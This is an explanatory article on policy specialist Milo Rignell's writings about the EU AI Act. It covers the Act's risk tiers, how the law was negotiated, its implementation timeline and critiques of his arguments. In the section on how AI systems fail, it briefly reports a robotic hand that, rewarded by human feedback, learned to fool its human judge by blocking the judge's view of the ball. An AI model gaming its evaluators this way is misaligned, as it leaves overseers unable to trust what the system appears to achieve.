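# Milo Rignell on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

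## Who Milo Rignell is and what the AI Act does

Milo Rignell is a policy specialist who led AI and digital policy work at Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for uses of AI that can do more harm. Between April 2021 and January 2024, Rignell published five texts relevant to the law or the institutions that would apply it.

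According to Institut Montaigne, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, co-founded an online education start-up in 2015 and joined the think tank in 2018 as chief of staff to its director. He then ran its innovation programme, where he launched a mathematics programme for primary schools and Destination AI, an online course in the basics of AI that has drawn more than 300,000 learners. According to a separate Institut Montaigne profile, he began leading its digital policy work in 2022, so his two 2021 articles on AI regulation predate that role. The role also covered cybersecurity, blockchain, digital infrastructure and the supply of technical staff.

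Rignell later became head of operations at LightOn, a French company that sells generative AI to businesses. According to LightOn's *Our Team* page, his duties include finance, legal affairs, staff and outreach, which covers public policy. The company doesn't say when he joined, but he was still at the institute when he published his January 2024 paper, whose author note describes him as the institute's resident expert on digital matters. All five texts therefore predate the move.

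The first is *The EU Must Do More to Foster Trust in AI* (22 April 2021), which he wrote with Georgina Wright, a colleague at the institute. He then wrote *On the European Path to Artificial Intelligence* (27 August 2021), the policy paper *Investing in Safe and Trustworthy AI* (April 2023), the article *AI: The Balancing Act Between Technological Advancement and Global Governance* (28 July 2023) and *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* ("For a French AI authority", January 2024). These are few publications for almost three years of negotiation, and most of his other articles from 2021 and 2022 concern European investment and finance.

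### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, mainly by what people use them for. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, in a definition reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

The law bans uses in the top category outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result.

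High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, are the tier below banned systems. To sell one, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity.

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in either of two cases. In the first, the system is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that product safety law already requires an outside body to check. In the second, the system has a use listed as sensitive in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. A system on that list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, a judgement the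 provider makes itself. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it has to show the assessment to the authorities only if they ask.

The third level carries only transparency duties. A customer-service chatbot, for example, must tell people they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into the lowest level and gets no new duties. The Commission expects most AI systems to pose limited or no risk, so the Act's heavier requirements apply to a minority of products.

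### How a company shows that it complies

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The maker of the CV-sorting tool would test its product and its internal procedures against the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. For remote biometric identification, an independent "notified body" must take part unless the provider has followed the relevant European standards in full. For AI inside a regulated product, the check is part of the assessment that the product already undergoes.

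The requirements are broad. The requirement that a system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, doesn't specify what an engineer should measure. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. These are European technical standards, written at the Commission's request, that turn a legal requirement into procedures and tests. Companies don't have to follow them, but those that do get a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority that thinks their system breaks the law has to show why.

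These standards are very late. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. The Act leaves its technical content to these standards, so it cannot work as designed until they are written, and the delay was a major reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

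### Models and systems

The four levels fit a product with a definite use much better than a single piece of software that can draft a contract, write code and answer medical questions. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for such software. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, based on a distinction between models and systems.

The Act requires a general-purpose AI model to have "significant generality", meaning that the trained model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build it into many different products. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes this definition. In 2023 people often called these models foundation models. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product built on such a model, with an interface and whatever else a user needs. For example,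 ChatGPT was a system that OpenAI built on the model GPT-4.

The distinction determines which company has which duties. Suppose a recruitment firm builds its CV-sorting tool on another company's model. The model's developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, regardless of what anyone later does with the model. The recruitment firm, as provider of the finished tool, has the high-risk duties. It needs information from the developer to meet them, because it can hardly show that the tool is accurate and unbiased if it knows nothing about the model.

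The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models because of what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). The developer must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. The Act classifies systems by their use and models by their capability, and both classifications can apply to the same product.

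### How the EU made the law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament must then both accept the same text. Each first settles its own position. The Council usually needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the country holding its rotating six-month presidency steers the drafting. In the Parliament, committees prepare amendments and the full chamber votes on them.

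The Parliament and the Council nearly always take different positions, so the Parliament's lead members on the file and the Council presidency meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. They work through the draft article by article and trade concessions between articles. The Commission has no vote at this stage, but it helps with drafting and gives technical advice. A trilogue deal is provisional, and the Parliament and the Council must each approve the final wording before it becomes law.

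The AI Act took a little over three years to become law. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. In 2022, France proposed rules for general-purpose AI during its Council presidency, and the Council agreed its position that December. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and trilogues began immediately. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, after a late dispute over foundation models. Formal approval followed in spring 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, but governments still have to set penalties and name the authorities that supervise it.

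Rignell's first text appeared the day after the proposal, when almost everything in it could still change. The policy paper of April 2023 came two months before the Parliament's vote, and the July article came out during the trilogues. By January 2024 the negotiators had settled the main content of the law, and a French author could influence mainly how France would apply it.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

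After the Act's entry into force, its parts apply from different dates. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and two related regulations.

Trilogues on the delay broke down in late April 2026 over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The centre-right in the Parliament, with German backing, wanted such products to comply with their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several member states objected. Without a deal, the high-risk rules would have started in August with most of the standards missing.

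On 7 May, negotiators reached a provisional deal after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it later that month. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, which was six days before the old deadline.

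The compromise removed overlapping safety rules for machinery. Medical devices stayed within the Act's high-risk regime, but the Commission may now waive particular requirements where a sectoral law already gives equal protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement, in its preamble, to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. Since 2025, companies had been required to "ensure" that staff understand AI well enough, but under the Omnibus they only have to take measures that support staff learning.

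The resulting timetable, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement of these, the bans, the literacy duty and the model rules |
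| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test systems before release |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
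| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The December 2026 rules took effect only days ago. Breaching the new ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and breaching the marking duty carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, has also begun actively supervising general-purpose models. National authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share in enforcing other parts of the Act. For a year, until 2 August 2026, model providers had duties but faced no penalty from the Commission. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, which Mätzler reads as a sign of active enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026)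 reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The high-risk tier, the core of the 2021 proposal, is the main part of the Act that does not yet apply. Its postponement has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For the uses in Annex III, the delay gives companies sixteen more months to launch products under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities are not permanently exempt, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

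## His response to the Commission's proposal in 2021

Rignell published his first article on the law, *The EU Must Do More to Foster Trust in AI*, with Georgina Wright on 22 April 2021, the day after the Commission's proposal. Rignell and Wright compared the proposal with the Chinese and American AI strategies, which both aimed at technological leadership, whereas the Commission wanted Europe to become "the global hub for trustworthy AI". They didn't object to grading rules by risk and called transparency and legal oversight necessary, but they had two reservations.

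One concern was that developers might find strict rules too constraining and launch their projects elsewhere, for example in the United States, where rules were more flexible. Rignell and Wright presented this as a possibility, and gave no figures or examples of companies considering leaving.

They put more weight on the other reservation, that rules alone would not make the public trust AI. Citizens also needed to understand what AI is, how it works and what it cannot do. They expected this knowledge to speed up adoption, because more students would discover careers in AI and more managers would see uses for it in their industries. They also expected it to increase scrutiny of AI in daily life, for instance in newsfeeds.

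Their model was Finland, which launched an online course in 2018 that trained more than 1% of its population. They then promoted Destination AI, a course Institut Montaigne had launched in April 2020 with the training company OpenClassrooms and the Abeona Foundation. More than 150,000 people had taken it by then. Rignell had set up the course, so he was partly recommending his own project. The enrolment figure shows interest in the course, but not whether it changed how much people trusted AI.

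### How accurate their summary was

For an article published within a day, the summary of the proposal is good, but it gets the top fine wrong. Rignell and Wright wrote that companies breaking the rules for "risky" systems could face fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or €20 million if that was more. Article 71 of the proposal set three ceilings:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company (whichever is higher) |
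|---|---|
| Banned practices; data requirements for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% of turnover |
| Other requirements | €20 million or 4% |
| False or incomplete information to authorities | €10 million or 2% |

They had reported the middle tier of fines, which was correct for most high-risk duties. But they left out the 6% maximum, which would have worried companies most, and so understated their own case about deterrence. That figure was already public. On the day of the proposal, the law firm Morrison Foerster published a note titled *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%*.

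They also described the ban on "real time" facial recognition too broadly. It covered only police use of the software in publicly accessible spaces. They were right that the draft banned social scoring only for governments. In November 2021, the Council of the EU proposed extending that ban to private companies.

### The August article

Four months later, in *On the European Path to Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote alone, Rignell (2021) now described regulation as one of Europe's strengths. He divided the EU's strategy into "excellence" and "trust", and judged that Europe was well behind on excellence. Of the 25 institutions best represented at NeurIPS 2019, a leading research conference, 18 were American and none was a European company. The United States trained about 20% of the best AI researchers but employed 60% of them. Europe trained nearly as many, but more than half left after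 their studies.

He thought Europe had two advantages on trust. The first was that it was early. The EU could export its rules, as it had with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He thought global companies might adopt the EU's rules across their business, since one product built to the strictest standard can be cheaper than a separate version for each market, or other countries might model their own laws on the Act. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect".

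The second advantage was a public with high standards for new technology. Rignell added that these standards had to be well informed, and cited conspiracy theories about 5G networks as a warning. He again recommended Destination AI for this purpose.

The argument for education stayed the same between April and August, but the worry about developers leaving disappeared. Rignell didn't explain the change, and because Wright co-wrote the first article, it's hard to know whether he had changed his mind. The two positions are compatible, since rules can drive some developers away and still spread abroad. But his August figures weaken the April argument about developers leaving, because Europe was already losing most of its best researchers before it had any AI law. He attributed America's appeal to the resources and research conditions at its leading companies and laboratories.

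### Have developers left?

The relocation argument became common. Executives used it in open letters against the Act, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). The April article didn't address a weakness in the argument, which is that the Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. A start-up that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply if it kept its European customers.

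European start-ups were already moving to the United States before the Act. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) cites an estimate that about 10% of the EU's scale-ups (fast-growing young companies) relocate, around 85% of them to the United States. Nearly 30% of European start-ups worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021, when the Act was at most a proposal. According to ERA Portal Austria's summary of the study (2026), companies move towards venture capital, large markets, experienced sales staff and more predictable regulation. Most move only part of the business, often the legal headquarters, and keep research and engineering in the EU.

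Access to capital seems to matter a great deal. In *New evidence on startup relocation*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that 3.3% to 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate, against 0.3% to 0.5% of comparable start-ups without it. Some of that gap may exist because investors choose companies that already plan to expand abroad. In a survey reported in ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 24% of founders said they had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it, but that figure covers regulation of every kind.

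There is better evidence that the Act is costly for companies that stay. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, held in September and October 2025. Most of the companies supported the Act's aims, and the software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, but companies objected to the cost and duplication. The online bank N26 said that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed. Some companies were limiting or avoiding high-risk AI even when they lost business by doing so, and others reported slower product development and hesitant customers. Small companies struggled most, because they have no legal department to share the work. The paper's account of the Act's effects mentions no company that moved abroad.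 With so few interviews, it can show what kinds of burden exist but not how common each one is.

The industry group ACT | The App Association commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. According to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. The requirements mostly concerned data handling and safety checks, so data protection law probably explains part of the result.

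The number of companies facing the heavier costs depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The German AI association KI Bundesverband surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU and concluded that 33% to 50% of their systems would be high-risk. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects high-risk uses to be a small minority. The association was campaigning for changes to the law, and its survey predates the final text, which exempts low-risk systems on the list of high-risk uses. Meyers's estimate is more plausible for the economy as a whole, although the share among start-ups in recruitment or health could still be close to the association's figures.

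Meyers also notes that technology companies have sometimes delayed or paused AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. This is the closest match to Rignell and Wright's prediction that developers would launch their projects elsewhere, since a company that releases a product in America first is doing so even if none of its staff move. Even so, Meyers thinks other factors explain much more of Europe's weak growth than regulation does.

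EU lawmakers have since accepted part of the complaint about costs. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they call the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and blame the same delays that led them to postpone the high-risk rules. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected simpler documentation and similar relief for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year. Because the high-risk rules don't apply yet, companies have so far reported only on preparing for them.

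### Do rules or lessons create trust?

The claim that rules alone would not create trust has held up better. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the proposal, a high-risk system could go on sale as trustworthy once its remaining risks were judged acceptable, in most cases by its own developer. A certificate does not settle whether a system deserves trust, or the separate question of whether people trust it.

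They also point out that researchers don't know which way the causation runs. People may accept a technology's risks because they trust the institutions that manage them, in which case the Act works only if people already trust it. Or they may trust the institutions because they already like the technology, and then the technology's results will matter more than any legal label. Their review covers AI in public services, and none of its experiments and surveys had participants from the EU, so it gives more reason to doubt the Commission's theory than to accept a rival one.

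Rignell and Wright expected education to increase both adoption and scrutiny, but Laux and colleagues found in the same review that technological literacy had only small effects on trust. Laux and colleagues also cite Drew's report on research by British public bodies, in which people who knew more about technology were sometimes more suspicious of the government's use of data science. People who learn more about a system may decide not to use it, which is a good outcome if the system is bad. Laux and colleagues prefer to give the public a say in the decisions, for example by putting laypeople on the boards that assess AI risks, as The Regulatory Review describes.

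*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats the CE mark as a shortcut that lets people rely on a system without examining it themselves. Few people who buy a kettle understand its wiring. If certification worked as well for AI as it does for kettles, citizens would need much less of the knowledge that Rignell and Wright wanted them to have. But certification requires checks that people have reason to trust, and providers will carry out most of the checks on Annex III systems themselves.

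The 2021 proposal included no duty on education, but Article 4 of the final law made companies that provide or use AI systems responsible for their staff's AI literacy. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission first proposed to remove this duty from companies and have the Commission and the member states encourage literacy instead. The law firm Taylor Wessing called this change one of the most controversial in the package.

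Parliament and the Council kept the duty but weakened it. Companies must support staff learning, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The Commission must publish practical examples, and it and the member states must support companies' efforts. In the preamble, the European Union explains that a strict duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones. The change took effect days before enforcement of Article 4 began, so the authorities could never enforce the original duty.

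Rignell and Wright wanted the whole population to be taught about AI, but neither version provides for this. Article 4 covers employees and others who operate AI systems for a company. Teaching the general public is still mostly left to national governments and courses such as Destination AI.

### Have the rules spread?

The AI Act reaches beyond the EU to some extent through companies, one of the two routes that Rignell described in August 2021. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which covers four African countries, reports that some organisations outside the EU fall directly under the law because they supply AI systems to European clients or because people in the EU use their systems' output. Others encounter it through contracts, when European customers ask for audits or evidence of AI governance before they will buy.

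But this is narrower than what Rignell had in mind. A Kenyan supplier that documents a product for a German client is complying to sell in Europe, and may not do the same for customers at home. Companies that withhold features from Europe are also treating it as a separate market rather than adopting its rules everywhere. Some researchers still forecast a wider effect, including in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025).

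Other countries have borrowed selectively from the EU AI Act, but no large economy has adopted all of it. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk tier, but it bans no uses outright and its fines are far lower. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. The United States has no comparable federal law, though some states have their own rules. Countries with similar categories did not necessarily copy the EU.

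The EU has also lost some of the head start Rignell was counting on. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules are due to apply.

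## His April 2023 case for regulating general-purpose AI

Rignell's longest text on the AI Act is *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI*, an 80-page policy paper that Institut Montaigne published in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He is its only named author. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators.

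Rignell began with the shift from single-purpose to general-purpose AI. Until recently, an AI system that read medical scans could do nothing else. ChatGPT could do mathematics and literature homework, and Google DeepMind's Gato could perform more than 600 tasks, from chatting to moving robotic arms. New abilities, such as arithmetic, sometimes appeared without warning as models grew. He expected AI to become a decisive advantage for companies and countries, and cited private investment of $92 billion in 2022, almost 20 times the 2013 figure.

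Rignell thought the technology was dangerous because AI systems fail in ways their own developers don't predict and because people can misuse them. Software that searches for medicines can also find lethal molecules, and software that writes code can help attackers find weaknesses in other software. He compared AI with nuclear technology, but noted that repurposing a drug-discovery program is much easier and cheaper than taking over a uranium enrichment plant.

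Europe was also far behind in private investment. In 2021, private investors put $52.87 billion into AI in the United States, $17.21 billion in China and $6.42 billion in the EU. Rignell doubted that Europe could close the eight-to-one gap with the United States by using the same strategy as its rivals, even with a lot of public money.

He thought money would matter less in safety. Larger models do better at most tasks, but he cited a 2021 test, TruthfulQA, in which larger models were no more truthful than smaller ones. Progress in safety would therefore need new ideas, as well as the safety engineering that European makers of aircraft and trains knew well. He concluded that safe AI was both necessary for Europe's security and its best way to compete.

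### Three ways AI systems fail

Rignell took his list of technical problems from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. The first is robustness, meaning that a system works reliably in unfamiliar situations. His example was software that learned to recognise malignant tumours from images doctors had already diagnosed. The images of malignant tumours more often contained a ruler for measuring the growth, so the software treated rulers as a sign of cancer. It would do well on similar images but badly in a clinic that measures every growth, or none.

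Explainability is a person's ability to see why a system gives the answer it does. Rignell used the tumour software as an example again, because anyone who could see that it relied on the ruler would have found the fault sooner. Engineers can watch a machine-learning system change during training, but they don't know what each change does.

The third problem is specifying a system's objective correctly. In Rignell's account, Amazon introduced a tool in 2014 to pre-select job applicants. Amazon wanted the best candidates, but the tool's goal was to find people who resembled those the company had hired before, which was a poor substitute. Few of those earlier hires were women, so the tool learned to discriminate against women, and a more robust version would only have done so more reliably.

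Rignell expected this problem to get worse as systems became more capable. He described an experiment in which people rewarded a robotic hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to mislead the person judging it by placing itself between that person and the ball. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same kind of human feedback.

### Why the Act's categories did not fit

The tumour software and the Amazon tool each had a single purpose, which suits the Act's risk levels. The developer knows that purpose and can test the system for it, for example by removing the rulers from the images or comparing the scores of equally qualified men and women.

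The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort CVs, summarise medical notes or write adverts. It therefore can't easily decide which training data are representative or how many errors are acceptable. The customer knows the purpose but usually can't inspect or repair the model. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI* that companies using a model over the internet cannot see "under the hood". Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) recommended that the original developer and the companies that adapt its system share responsibility.

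Rignell wanted general-purpose systems to meet safety requirements from the design stage, "regardless of the use case planned thereafter". He used "AI model" and "AI system" as synonyms, so unlike the final Act, he didn't divide the duties between a model's developer and the company that builds a product on it.

### Was France first?

Rignell wrote that France was the first country to propose including general-purpose AI in the Act. He also wrote that France had introduced the term during its Council presidency in the first half of 2022, but Slovenia, which held the presidency before France, had already used it in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) of 29 November to keep these systems out of the law. Under the Slovenian text, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself create any duties, but a company that put one to a regulated use, or built it into a regulated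 product, became the provider and took on all the duties.

His claim that France was the first country to propose including these systems is harder to judge. France's text of 13 May 2022 was the first from a Council presidency to place duties on their developers. But the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reports that several member states had already sent suggestions on the Slovenian article. It doesn't list them, so another government may have asked for such duties earlier.

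Members of the European Parliament were already considering rules for general-purpose AI before France reversed the Council's approach. In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), dated 3 March, Eva Maydell proposed that developers give technical help to companies using their systems and register the systems in an EU database. According to the Future of Life Institute, Axel Voss had suggested something close to covering general-purpose AI by default. In April the two lead members on the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, opposed any exception for general-purpose AI in an explanatory statement to the European Parliament (2022), although their draft report contained no amendment on the subject.

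### What France's text would have required

In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), France replaced the Slovenian article with three others covering any general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. Where the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, the developer had to consider its possible high-risk uses instead.

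The developer would have had to manage risks, meet the rules on training data, supply instructions and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have had to write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, assess its own compliance, sign a declaration of conformity and monitor the system after release. Other companies building high-risk products on the system would have had to receive the information they needed from the developer, subject to protection for trade secrets. France left out the requirements on logging and human oversight.

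Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. So were developers that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If these developers later found a statistically significant pattern of misuse, they had to act against it. The second exemption was a serious weakness, because a developer that didn't want to assess its model against every use on the high-risk list could rule those uses out. A recruitment firm would then have had to find another model or take on the duties alone.

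The reactions Williams collected in June 2022 were divided. Edwards called the text "a big improvement" but thought the protection for trade secrets could make the duty to share information almost worthless. Benifei wanted all the high-risk requirements to apply, and opposed self-assessment and the exemption for smaller companies. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a technology industry trade association, objected that most customers would not use these systems for high-risk purposes. She cited estimates that compliance would cost €100,000 to €300,000 for a single AI product.

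The Council then put off the decision in its late 2022 position, which left the Commission to adapt the duties later through implementing acts (detailed rules made under a law already in force), according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. The Council had already replaced France's proposal when Rignell called on the EU to implement it in April 2023.

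### How Rignell would have changed it

Rignell's Recommendation 7 in the Institut Montaigne paper endorses the French proposal, but its conditions would have changed that proposal considerably.

| | Slovenia, November 2021 | France, May 2022 | Rignell, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems covered | None, unless someone gives them a regulated use | Those with possible high-risk uses | All those able to do a wide variety of tasks |
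| Duties before release | None | Most high-risk requirements | High-risk requirements "to the extent possible" |
| Checks | None | Self-assessment | Tests of generality and a dedicated conformity assessment |
| Exemptions | Not needed | Smaller companies; developers that exclude high-risk uses | None mentioned |

Developers would first run "generality tests" to find out which tasks a system could do, whether it counted as general-purpose and which high-risk uses it might have. If a developer didn't run them, a public body could require it to. Rignell suggested using benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) such as Google's BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks in subjects from linguistics to biology. He didn't say how many tasks a system would have to do, or how well, to count as general-purpose.

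Even so, Rignell's tests would have improved on France's definition, which depended on what the provider intended the system to do. His tests were based on what the system could do, so a company couldn't avoid them by rewording its instructions. They also suited models with abilities their developers hadn't expected.

General-purpose systems would then have to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible. Rignell wanted to simplify this with a risk management system and a conformity assessment that didn't depend on a particular use. After release, a developer that learned of a new high-risk use would have to report it to the regulator and meet the duties that came with it. If a customer used the system dangerously, the developer would have to ask for a change, correct the fault, or restrict or withdraw access.

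Rignell wanted these duties to apply to few systems, and he thought only a small number of large models from the biggest companies and laboratories would qualify. He wrote that speech recognition, which is useful in many products but is a single task, should be left out. France's definition had named speech recognition as an example of a general-purpose function, so on this point he wanted a narrower law than the one he endorsed. The paper lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft France among the members of Institut Montaigne, and his proposal would have put new duties on at least Google.

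### Audits, a sandbox and an incident database

France was to carry out recommendations 8 to 10 through its future AI regulator. Rignell first wanted a trial audit, because he thought French companies and auditors were far from ready to check AI systems. Some systems keep changing after release, so auditors need to monitor them almost continuously rather than certify them once. In the trial, volunteer companies would be audited before the law applied, without penalties or damage to their reputation, so that the auditors could be frank. He also expected insurers to encourage audits. They cover aircraft accidents only if the aircraft meets many standards, and could do the same for AI.

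In Appendix 5 he described the draft Act's conformity assessment, and noted that when an outside body checks a system, it also returns for periodic audits. But he was inconsistent about the role of the CNIL, France's data protection authority. He said it might be a notified body, which examines AI systems (Recommendation 7), or the notifying authority, which approves those bodies (Appendix 5). His generality tests needed an authority that could demand them from a company such as OpenAI, and he did not make clear which authority that would be.

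He also didn't say whether an outside body would have to assess general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute had proposed such a requirement in 2022. On 30 March 2023, the European affairs committee of the French Senate (2023) asked for outside assessment of AI systems in general and for specific duties on providers of general-purpose AI.

Recommendation 9 was to create a French regulatory sandbox. Spain had launched a pilot in June 2022, but Rignell thought it had few technical resources. He wanted companies in the French sandbox to be able to get legal advice and also to test their systems, including general-purpose ones, with the LNE, France's national testing laboratory.

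Rignell based the incident database in Recommendation 10 on civil aviation, where people must report certain types of incident and the authorities collect the reports in a European database. The proposal follows well from his view that developers can't predict a system's faults, since they and the regulator then have to learn from the faults that occur. He left open whether the law should require companies to report incidents or encourage them to by protecting commercial secrets.

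### Safety as an industrial strategy

The first six recommendations concern research. Rignell proposed putting €100 million of public money into a French programme modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme was meant to produce one or two companies that could compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. At European level, he wanted a research "flagship" of about €1 billion, looser limits on state aid, or both. His other proposals were a presidential appeal to foreign researchers, a research centre on human preferences, two benchmarks, and safety teaching in publicly funded AI courses.

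These sums are small compared with the gap he described. EU flagships last about ten years, so €1 billion comes to €100 million a year, while Rignell reported that Anthropic had raised more than $700 million in under a year. He also listed a European partnership on AI, data and robotics worth €2.6 trillion. He must have meant billion, since €2.6 trillion is roughly France's annual economic output.

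His strategy therefore depended on Europe having an advantage in safety that money couldn't quickly buy, and his own evidence for this was mixed. In 2021, North America produced 75% of the papers at a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, while Europe and Central Asia produced 17%. He also attributed much of the recent progress of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to OpenAI's use of human feedback, so an American company was already making money from work on his third problem, specifying objectives.

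France had expertise in proving that the software in critical systems meets its specification. But those methods are much harder to apply to a chatbot because, as Rignell explained, nobody knows how to specify exactly what it should do.

He had a better argument that rules would help safe developers. Safe models cost more and take longer to build, so a careful company is at a disadvantage unless the law holds its rivals to the same standard. This is a good argument within the EU, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell there. The European Commission (2023) instead argued that regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate.

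The main objection is that the rules would burden European developers before they had caught up with American ones. An American company can spread the cost of compliance over worldwide sales, while a new European competitor, whose home market is the regulated one, may have to pay much of that cost before it has any revenue. Rignell had worried in 2021 that strict rules would drive developers away, and by November 2023 the French government was making a similar objection to binding rules for foundation models.

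Rignell gave only a partial answer. He proposed limiting the rules to the most general systems, simplifying procedures, and providing public funding and a sandbox. But the companies he wanted France to create would have built the kind of system the rules covered. He didn't discuss France's exemption for smaller companies, which would have protected these new companies at first.

He also wanted the United States to adopt similar standards through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, and hoped the G20 would agree to ban AI systems that are not aligned with human interests. Without similar rules abroad, careful developers would still be at a disadvantage outside Europe. The United States has since moved away from this idea. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed a non-binding declaration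 on safe and trustworthy AI that about 60 countries endorsed, according to the French think tank Ifri.

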